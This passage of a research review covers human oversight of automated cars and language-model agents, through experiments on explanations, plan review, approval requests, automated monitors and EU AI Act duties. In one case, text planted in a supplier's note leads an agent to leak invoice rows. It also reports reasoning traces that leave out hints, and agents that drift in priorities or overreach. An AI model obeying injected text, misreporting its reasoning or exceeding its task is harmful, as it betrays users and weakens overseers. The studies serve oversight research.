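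The experiment offers little evidence that a reason takes too long to absorb, since drivers who heard the longest message steered best. But the messages differed in content and were all given at the same moment, so the experiment did not test timing. The car also braked only for real hazards, so drivers never had to decide whether to override it.

### Before or after the car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues, in *Look who's talking now* (2019), directly compared explanations given before and after a car acted. Each of their 32 participants took four simulated trips in a car that did all the driving. On one trip, a voice explained each unexpected action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On another, it explained the action within a second afterward, for example "Emergency vehicle on shoulder, changed lanes." On a third, the car gave its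 reason and then asked for permission to act. On the fourth, it gave no explanation.

Participants rated their trust highest when the explanation came before the action. Averaged together, early and late explanations did not significantly raise trust compared with no explanation. Timing had no significant effect on anxiety or workload. Du and colleagues point out that explanations given before the action had also improved people's attitudes in earlier experiments, while those in an experiment by Körber and others, given after the car had asked the driver to take over, had not.

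The comparison is flawed because the events differed between trips. The trip with late explanations included a truck that stopped abruptly ahead, which could lower trust regardless of what the voice said. The bigger problem for oversight research is that the car always acted reasonably and the researchers had told participants not to take over, which nobody did. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an early explanation leads to well-calibrated trust or would make people trust a faulty car just as much.

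Participants had control only on the trip where the car asked for permission. They rated their trust in that car lower than in the one that only explained itself beforehand, and thought it less intelligent. But when they ranked the four trips by trust, they placed these two about equally. A manufacturer that relied on satisfaction ratings might well drop the design that gives the person a veto.

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) measured takeovers by 30 drivers in a simulated car, which asked them to take control when it reached its limits, for example in fog. On one trip, a small robot in the car told them what was happening and why, all at once. On the other, it gave the reason only if they asked. For half the drivers, a third of the robot's information was wrong.

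Drivers with the accurate robot took over faster on both trips. They also complied with more requests, but only on the trip where they had to ask for reasons. This difference in compliance is based on very few cases, since drivers declined only nine of about 240 requests. It is also hard to tell from this experiment which way of giving reasons is better, because every driver got reasons on request on the second trip, after some practice. The researchers timed takeovers from the end of the spoken request, which leaves out the time drivers spent listening to it.

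### Failures the car does not announce

Oversight matters most when an automated car fails without alerting the driver. In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), Wang, Yan and colleagues put 48 drivers through six of these "silent failures" each in a simulator. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, and the car neither reacted nor gave a warning.

The researchers projected information onto the driver's view of the road. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected. Another saw a green line showing where the car planned to go over the next three to five seconds. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. During a failure, the hazard had no box, the green line ran into it, or both. Drivers could see the error in the display only if they compared it with the road.

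Drivers took control in about 85% of the failures. Daylight and hazards in plain view had a large effect on whether they did so, but the type of display had no significant effect. However, drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness higher than those without a display. Those who saw the planned path, with or without boxes, trusted the car more, by about 16 to 21 points on a scale where ratings ranged from 0 to 91. They gave these ratings just after the car had failed, so the extra trust is hardly reassuring.

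Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the displays helped indirectly, by raising situation awareness, which helped drivers take over. The second step is doubtful because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may feel more aware for that reason alone, a problem the researchers acknowledge. They also report lower awareness ratings at night in their results but higher ones in their discussion.

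The best estimate of the planned path's overall effect is also close to zero. The researchers' model estimates an indirect gain of 0.33 through awareness and a loss of 0.34 by other routes, though the loss is not statistically significant by itself. The green line seems to have made people trust the car more without making them better at catching its failures.

This is weak evidence against displays, because only 12 drivers tested each type. The researchers calculated that they had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path did improve responses to silent failures. Every driver had practiced with a silent failure and the assigned display beforehand, so the experiment tested what live information adds to training, not whether it can replace it.

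Research on driving has not settled the question of timing. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025), a review of the field, lists "generating timely explanations" among the tasks for future research. It also describes an experiment in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust once the car had clearly shown its limitations. This is the kind of learning Miller counts on, provided that people still remember it when they need it.

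### Does earlier understanding last?

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) taught people how an AI system worked and tested them again days later. The 62 participants used an online radio service that chose songs based on the listener's feedback. Half had a 15-minute tutorial on using the service. The others had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how the service worked, including how it judged that two artists were similar and where it got the words it used to describe artists. Everyone could then use the service freely until a final session on the fifth day.

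The researchers asked six multiple-choice questions about how to make the service behave in a particular way. The group given an extra 15 minutes of teaching scored higher on both the first day and the fifth, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. The extra teaching therefore produced knowledge that lasted, and the other group did not catch up through days of ordinary use. This supports Miller's view that it is worth teaching people about a system before they use it.

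It also weakens Endsley's argument that learning systems change too quickly for people to keep up. Each radio station changed as it learned from its listener, but the extra teaching covered the general method, which stayed the same. A mental model of how a system learns can therefore stay correct while the system's outputs change.

Participants whose mental models improved most during the study were more likely to get the service working to their satisfaction. This is only a correlation, and people who cared more about music may have tried harder both to understand the service and to get it working. Radio listeners also have plenty of time to think, and a bad song does no harm. The experiment shows that the effects of teaching can last for several days, but not that people can use what they learned when they have two seconds to react.

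Predicting what a system will do is a closer test of what an overseer needs. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 124 people and an AI agent that played a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points, participants predicted which part of the board the agent would attack, and then saw its choice. One group got no explanation of the choice, one saw highlights of what the agent was paying attention to, one saw bars showing the rewards it expected, and one saw both the highlights and the bars.

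At the end, participants who had seen both types of explanation gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than those who had seen none. Neither type alone produced a significant improvement. But success at predicting the agent's moves varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and there was no evidence that any group improved over time. Explanations of earlier moves did not noticeably help people foresee later ones. Two hours may have been too short, though, and differences in difficulty between the decisions could have hidden some improvement.

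The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent mental model of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its own. So they built another agent that plans by predicting the next few states of the game, which allows its explanations to show those predictions. In a small comparison with 22 people, those who saw the predictions made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while those who did not see them made 20.

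### Reviewing what an agent did

The same researchers also thought people needed a method for studying explanations. They adapted the after-action review, a debriefing that the US Army devised in the 1970s, in which soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. In early studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said that reviewing an AI agent this way helped them organize their thoughts, and they showed that some of the agent's predictions were false.

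Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then tested the method against a control group in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). Their 65 participants knew strategy games but had never taken an AI class. They watched a replay of a game the agent lost, and looked for problems in its reasoning at two points, with 10 to 40 minutes for each. Everyone saw the same explanation, which showed several moves the agent had considered, what it predicted would follow, and its estimated chance of winning. The explanations contained ten known faults. These had occurred naturally, but the researchers had exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice.

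Both groups predicted the agent's move before watching it. The control group then wrote down what the agent had done and searched the explanation however they liked. The review group also wrote down why they thought the agent had made its decisions and what they would change. They then searched the explanation one row at a time. For each problem they marked, they answered similar questions and could add a label.

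| Average per person | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

The review nearly tripled the share of faults that people found, even though the explanations were the same. Some disappointing results for explanations may therefore reflect how people read them rather than what they contain. But the review group also spent significantly more time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the questions rather than the extra time. Even with the review, people missed about three quarters of the faults. Most of the problems they reported did not match a known fault, so an overseer who acted on every report would often interfere with sound reasoning.

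Many of the faults were also unusually easy to verify. In one, the agent predicted that a building would produce two soldiers in a round, but the rules allowed only one, so a participant who knew the rules could be certain the prediction was wrong. An agent's poor judgment about a military plan or a patient is harder to verify because it doesn't break a rule like this.

Participants also found these faults during the review, with the explanation in front of them. They did not then supervise the agent in a live game, so it is unknown whether they would have stopped it from making a bad move. Reviews are still useful if developers fix the faults that people find, but this experiment does not show that a debriefing prepares the overseer for the next mission.

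### Feeling that one understands

An explanation can leave people thinking they understand a system better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Many people, for example, think they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. In Körber's driving experiment, as Du and colleagues summarize it, explanations given after a takeover request made drivers feel that they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. Designers can't infer from this feeling whether those drivers would anticipate the next request.

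Participants' good descriptions of an agent can mislead researchers too. If Dodge and colleagues had asked participants only to describe the agent, the combined explanations would have looked like a success, but the prediction test showed that participants could do little with what they had learned. Khanna and colleagues cite a similar finding by Tullio and others, whose explanations corrected some misconceptions but left the overall structure of people's mental models largely unchanged.

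The scoring in the radio experiment penalized false confidence. A right answer earned one to four points, depending on how sure the participant was, and a wrong answer lost one to four. Suppose two people each get four of the six questions right. One is completely sure of every answer and scores 8 (4 × 4 − 2 × 4). The other is completely sure of the right answers but doubtful about the wrong ones, and scores 14 (4 × 4 − 2 × 1). The second person would make the better overseer, because they know which answers to check. Kulesza and colleagues also compared the groups without counting confidence and found nearly the same difference, so the extra teaching had not merely made people more confident.

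These experiments give researchers good reason not to rely on feelings of understanding, but they do not measure how much overseers overestimate their own understanding. To measure that, researchers would have to ask overseers to rate their understanding and then give the same people a prediction test. A gap between ratings and test scores would matter most among people who had heard a clear explanation, since they would have the least reason to ask for another.

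### When an update moves the errors

A correct understanding of a system can also become a problem when the system changes. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still lead its users to make worse decisions. People learn where a system tends to fail and check those cases. If the new version fails in different cases, they may keep checking the old ones and miss the new errors.

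Suppose a program reads 100 scans and gets 20 wrong, all of them blurry. A radiologist has learned to ignore the program on blurry scans and reads those correctly unaided. An update then fixes 15 of the 20 errors but introduces 5 new ones on sharp scans, where the radiologist has learned to accept the program's answer.

| Scans read correctly, out of 100 | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
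| Program alone | 80 | 90 |
| Program and radiologist together | 100 | 95 |

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example, the new version gets 75 of those 80 scans right, so its compatibility is about 94%. They proposed training new versions with a penalty for errors the old version didn't make. This can make the program somewhat less accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't reliably predict how well the radiologist will do with the program.

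A live display would not warn the radiologist if the program were confident about the five sharp scans. The developer could warn the radiologist before the day's work begins, with a notice that the new version sometimes fails on sharp scans.

One notice may not be enough, however, because people cling to their mental models. The radiologist might read the warning, agree with it and keep trusting the sharp scans out of habit.

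### Testing the whole chain

The National Academies committee expects explanations to improve a person's mental model, and the better mental model to improve situation awareness on later occasions. This makes oversight safer only if better awareness also leads people to step in when they should. The radio experiment supports the claim that explanations improve mental models, and shows that the improvement can last for days. The strategy game gives reason to doubt that better mental models improve awareness. Endsley's meta-analysis of situation awareness and performance supports the last step, from awareness to stepping in. But none of the experiments above followed the same people from an explanation on one day to a live error on a later day.

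Such an experiment could use the car that brakes for shadows. Three groups of drivers would learn that the car relies on cameras, that it can misidentify hard shadows as obstacles, and that this happens mostly under bridges and beside trees. One group would learn this in a briefing before a first drive, another from short labels on the windshield during the drive, and the third in a review afterward. A fourth group would spend the same amount of time on something unrelated. Everyone would have the same first drive, which would avoid the problem of different events in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

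A week later, all the drivers would take a prediction test and then drive on new roads. Half of each group would see a live outline around whatever the car had detected. The car would brake 30 times for real obstacles and 10 times for shadows. The researchers would count how often drivers let the car brake for obstacles and how often they pressed the accelerator when it braked for shadows. They would also use Endsley's SAGAT method, freezing the drive to ask what the car was reacting to and what it would do next. Unlike the ratings in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the answers would not depend on how drivers felt after a narrow escape.

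If the briefing and review groups did better than the unrelated-task group on the prediction test, the freeze questions and the shadows, even without the outline, the committee's chain and Miller's proposal would both have good support. If they did better on the prediction test but not on the freeze questions, their knowledge would not have improved their awareness while driving. If they did better on both but still let the car brake for shadows, they would have had trouble acting on what they knew. If the outline helped all four groups equally and earlier teaching added nothing, Endsley's emphasis on displays would look right. If the outline helped only the drivers who already knew about shadows, designers would need to provide both the teaching and the outline.

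For some drivers, an update between the two drives would stop the car from braking for shadows but make it brake for steam rising from the road. If the drivers who had learned about shadows then did worse than those who had learned nothing, their outdated knowledge would have hurt their performance. Giving half of them a one-sentence notice about the update would show whether a developer could prevent this that easily.

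The rarity of real failures would be the hardest thing to reproduce. Ten false alarms in one drive would keep almost anyone alert. A more realistic version would have a single false braking after an uneventful hour, but then each driver would provide only one result. The researchers would need about 170 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct overrides from 50% to 65%.

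## Overseeing AI agents built on language models

Someone who hands office work to an AI agent usually has enough time to judge what it is doing, unlike the driver of a braking car, but has far more to read than they want to. These agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and other software lets them browse the web, run code, edit files and send messages. One task can last minutes or hours, so the overseer can prepare it, watch it, interrupt it and inspect it afterward. Software developers already do all of this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, monitor it live and review its work at the end.

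### One task from start to finish

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, illustrates most of what an overseer can see while an agent works. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had 12 people give the prototype three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they visited four times a year.

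The agent first proposes a plan in plain words, perhaps to look up the ticket prices, look up the pass prices and compare the totals. The user can change any step and must accept the plan before the agent carries it out. The screen then shows the current step, a log describing each action, screenshots, and a live view of the browser, which the user can take over at any time. The reasoning trace, the text in which the language model works through the problem, might include a note that the agent can't find a price for the five-year-old and will estimate one. At the end, the agent gives an answer and a summary of how it got there.

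If the family also wanted the agent to buy the passes, the agent would have to ask them before paying. The developers sorted its actions by whether they can be undone. The agent can scroll a page freely but must always ask before uploading a file. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, the system uses a language model to decide whether the user needs to approve.

| Information | When it arrives | What it mainly supports |
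|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the work | A mental model of this one task, which helps the user interpret later steps |
| Current step, action log and live browser | During the work | Situation awareness |
| Approval request | Just before a risky action | Situation awareness, above all of what will happen next |
| Reasoning trace | During or after the work | Situation awareness if the user reads it live, and a mental model of the agent if they read it later |
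| Summary and full record | After the work | A judgment of the result, and a mental model of where the agent goes wrong |

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports what appear to be the same sessions in more detail. Even with all of this on the screen, 10 of 12 attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent estimated the child's price. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

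Current agents would surely make fewer mistakes on this task. But the user's request did not say where the family lived, so any agent would have to ask or make an assumption. The plan could not have shown this choice, because it came up only when the agent reached the ticket page.

### Does a plan help people catch mistakes?

Miller's supervisor learned the aircraft's plan before takeoff and could use it to interpret everything that happened afterward. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested something similar with 248 people and an agent that did six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action as it came up, some could do both, and others could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

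| Task | Neither | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set an alarm (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (good plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the software turned each step into a single action, so it left one transaction out. The plan looked complete to anyone who didn't know this rule, which the tutorial had explained but few participants applied. Approving each action did not help, since the proposed actions were all reasonable and the missing one never appeared. For the Japan trip, the plan was fine, and only people who checked the actions had a chance to correct the itinerary.

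Editing also damaged good plans, as in the alarm task. It made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and did not make people's trust in the plan more accurate. Of the participants who saw the flawed plans but could not edit them, only 3% to 21% distrusted them, depending on the task. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's, so the success rates are out of date. Flawed plans probably still look plausible, since newer models write even more convincingly.

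People seem to read plans more critically than other requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to permit a single action. A rejected plan need not contain a mistake, though. Magentic-UI's users mostly edited plans to add their own preferences. None of them had used the system before, and one said they were lenient about plans because they lacked an exact mental model of it.

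### Checking the work afterward

Many of Magentic-UI's users wanted to do something else while the agent worked and check the result later, but they found its log long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tried three shorter displays, with the full log still available, and asked 12 people whether the agent's answers were right. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions.

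Each display had its own tasks, with only two wrong answers, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible procedure and still misread a web page, and a flowchart of the procedure will not show the mistake.

The researchers then built the checklist into the log and compared it with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose slightly with the checklist, from 73% to 77%, but the averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole gain came from accepting two more right answers. The checklist reduced the time participants took to catch an error from about 271 seconds to 230. When they missed an error,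 it increased their confidence in the wrong judgment from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

People do no better when they check finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), although the researchers had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

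People rarely failed for lack of effort. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the supplied tests, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could reveal the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five of the 35 cases, people had such evidence and misread it.

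Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator, as participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not. Better programmers also fixed more defects. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no noticeable difference, so using agents may not teach people where the agents fail.

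A debriefing after the first three tasks seems to have helped. The researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did not check more often, but they were better at recognizing a defect when they saw one. Miller would predict this improvement, although practice may explain part of it. Participants' confidence stayed as high as before.

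A visible failure also made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after one in which the agent's code had failed its tests. They fixed 1 of 11 when one successful task came in between, but only six people were in that situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Approval requests

Agents ask for approval just before they act, which is the best time to ask, but they send many requests and most contain little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that users get the most information when they approve a plan or a change to a file, and the least from the most common request, a single line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and finds that the user's review contributed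 to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, and in 31, the request did not tell the user what the command would do to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

Many people stop reading agents' permission requests. Only 3 of the 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read them carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

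To measure the effect on oversight, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated program that judges each action and blocks risky ones stopped 89% of the same commands.

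Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on someone else's project in a test environment and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. But the test was more realistic than most experiments in one respect, because each person saw a single bad request among many harmless ones.

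*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent's request for permission should contain. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

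Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones into a statement of the consequence, in this case that the file came from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

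| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 32 |
| Instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 44 |
| Instruction and stated consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 43 |

People became warier, but they also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′), calculated from the pooled rates, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the stated consequence. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Compared with the full log, stating the consequence improved results by about 8 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range runs from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. For violations that depended on a chain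 of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

With the short description, Hossain's volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped. The tasks differed in many ways, but a person who finds that every second request is unsafe has good reason to read the next one, unlike a user whose last 50 requests were harmless. Gegoff and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when the Recommender was right 90% of the time, and the cost-of-checking rule explains why checking less is not simply carelessness. Hossain's results therefore show how well people can judge a request when they study it, not how well they would do during a working day.

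Experienced users seem to move from approving individual actions to stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in a study by Anthropic, new users of the company's coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the same study by jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions, and reports that the rate of interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Someone who interrupts the agent has evidently noticed something, while someone who clicks "approve" may not have. But these data don't show how many errors passed without an interruption.

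### What the software recorded and what the model says

An overseer's screen usually mixes two kinds of text that deserve different amounts of trust. One is the surrounding software's record of what the agent did, such as the command it ran or the file it opened. The other is the language model's own description of what it did and why.

In one Magentic-UI session, a user was ordering a pizza and two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the user believed this, but the browser showed only two. A record of the cart's contents, rather than a description of what the agent had done, would have exposed the mistake.

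Hossain and colleagues built their screens from a record of the commands the agent issued, their effects, and which files came from which others, without using the agent's own account. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their checklist on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green check mark. They suspect that the check marks contributed to the false confidence. People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with Hossain and colleagues' consequence statement than with the log. Designers have little reason to let an agent assess its own work, although the experiments are too different to prove that the source of the information caused these results.

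A record can show that the agent copied the invoice rows, but not why. To find out why, the overseer has to read the reasoning trace or ask the model, and neither gives a dependable account of what produced the output. Researchers have tested reasoning traces by adding a hint to a question. If the model then changes its answer to match the hint, the hint influenced it, and an accurate trace should mention it. In experiments with models from 2023 to 2025, traces often left the hint out and gave other reasons.

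Traces are still worth having. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps, those steps are part of how it reaches the answer, so they must contain some of its real reasoning. An overseer should take anything alarming in a trace seriously, but a trace that looks fine is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Reasons the model gives afterward, in reply to a question, call for even more caution because they may be only a plausible story.

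This weakens the case for using traces to build a mental model of the agent. A user who reads fifty traces may learn how the agent describes its work without learning what makes it fail. They would learn more about its failures from a record of its past errors.

### Can people share awareness with an agent and still lose control?

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that even good situation awareness may not be enough. They start from the theory of team situation awareness, which holds that teammates coordinate well when they perceive, interpret and predict a situation in compatible ways. When their views diverge, they notice the differences, discuss them and correct them. Lou and colleagues think this works only if each teammate's way of making decisions stays fairly stable.

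Lou and colleagues argue that AI agents break this condition through "open-ended agency," which has three parts. An agent can change its course of action midway. It produces fluent text and plans whose basis is hard to verify. What governs its choices can also change between sessions because of a new model version, new tools or stored information about the user. A person may therefore agree with everything the agent shows them while losing track of how it makes its decisions. They call this "oversight decoupling."

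They also doubt that more interaction corrects the problem, because an early step can commit the agent to a path that later steps follow. The person also responds to the agent's earlier output, so the two can reinforce each other's mistakes. Their main remedy is to have the agent get new authorization before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or hands work to outside tools. They also want it to show its intermediate goals, its trade-offs and what made it revise the plan.

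Their paper is a commentary and reports no experiment, but some of the studies above are consistent with it. In the currency task, people approved a series of sensible actions while half the job was left undone. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents doing more than they had been asked to do without ever crossing a permission boundary.

A defender of situation awareness can reasonably reply that the invoice case, which also looks like support, involved incomplete awareness. The reviewer who approved the file knew what the agent was about to send (level 1) but not what the file meant for the user's rule (level 2). When Hossain and colleagues supplied the missing information, unsafe approvals fell by more than half, so oversight improved along with awareness.

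Oversight decoupling would require a person to understand the situation fully and still not be in control. Suppose an agent buys office supplies for a year and, after two complaints about late deliveries, begins to weigh speed more heavily than price. The manager sees each order, understands it and finds it reasonable, but never decided to pay 15% more for speed. The screen shows each order accurately and in full, but the change is visible only across dozens of orders.

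Endsley would probably say that this manager lacks agent awareness, since she includes the system's goals and logic in what an operator needs to know. Lou and colleagues' proposal to show trade-offs and revisions would provide that information, so the disagreement is partly about how much the term "awareness" covers. Their argument adds that the overseer's understanding can become outdated without any sign, and that the agent, not the overseer, determines how fast this happens. A test would have people supervise such a buying agent, question them about both the current order and the agent's priorities, and check whether those who answer perfectly about the orders still miss the change in priorities.

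The proposed checkpoints are approval requests, and Anthropic's figures suggest that people would soon click through them if they came often. The higher rejection rate for plans gives some hope for a few checkpoints that each present a revised plan.

### One person, many agents

Magentic-UI lets a user run several tasks at once and marks those that need attention with a red dot. Its developers believe that running many agents is one of the technology's main benefits, and that people's ability to oversee them is the main limit. One participant said that watching the agent the whole time would defeat the purpose. But others found it hard to return to a task after leaving it, and two asked for a summary of each task's progress.

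A person overseeing ten agents has to rebuild their picture of the situation each time they switch between agents, whereas with one agent they only have to keep a single picture up to date. Knowing each agent's plan should help, for the same reason that it helped Miller's supervisor make sense of a short message. It will help less if the agents revise their plans while the person is busy elsewhere.

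Ten agents that each ask for approval every five minutes would make 120 requests an hour. At the 33 seconds that people typically took per request with Hossain's best screen, reviewing them all would take 66 minutes, more than the hour available. The screen with the short description would reduce this to about 33 minutes, but people using it approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Good results from one agent may also make a person less vigilant toward the next, if the decline in vigilance that Dissanayake and colleagues observed carries over between agents.

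There is little direct evidence on this. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a tool that helps one person coordinate and monitor several coding agents. In its user study, participants' ratings of whether they would supervise agents this way again rose significantly, but these ratings do not measure how many errors they would catch. Lou and colleagues limit their argument to one person and one agent. They think that when there are several agents, the agents' own expectations of what will happen may also conflict.

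Software can do the first round of checking and pass only the doubtful cases to a person. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether automated monitors can find important choices that an agent never mentioned to its user, and point to evidence the user can check. Such a monitor might have caught the estimated ticket price. Anthropic's automated check handles most actions without a person. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to manual approval.

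This saves the overseer much attention, but it leaves them dependent on what the software detects. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89% of the violations in their tests, and the reviewer would have had no warning of the rest. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the human testers stopped six of them. The other 110 would have caused damage. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

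## What EU law requires for overseers and for people affected by decisions

An AI system's overseer and the person its output affects are often different people, and the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires different information for each. If a program advises a bank to refuse a loan, the loan officer has to judge whether the advice is sound. If the bank refuses, the applicant wants to know why and whether the bank was entitled to.

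Most of the relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring and employment screening among them, and the Act also includes systems that help public authorities decide who gets benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, here the bank, which uses it in its work.

These rules do little directly for the driver of the braking car, because cars and aircraft come under their own EU product laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, explains that those laws will later include matching requirements.

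### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the AI Act's text as amended, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Deployers can use this information to build a mental model of the system. In the Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, lawmakers say that deployers should understand how the system works.

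The instructions must also describe any changes the provider had planned when the system was first assessed. This would warn a radiologist about a planned update that changes where the program makes errors, but not about an unplanned one.

Article 14 covers the overseer. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

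- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe halt.

Neither article clearly requires the system to provide explanations of its output. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide explanatory information only "where applicable," and overseers are to interpret the output with whatever tools are available.

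Article 12 requires automatic logs of events that help to identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but need not describe how the model works internally. The right excludes systems for critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can restrict it further.

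Lawmakers did not use the terms "mental model" and "situation awareness," so the third column of this table is an interpretation.

| Provision | Duty | Information it mainly calls for | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Instructions for use | Mental model, built before use | Deployer |
| Article 14 | Understand abilities and limits; resist automation bias | Mental model | Overseer |
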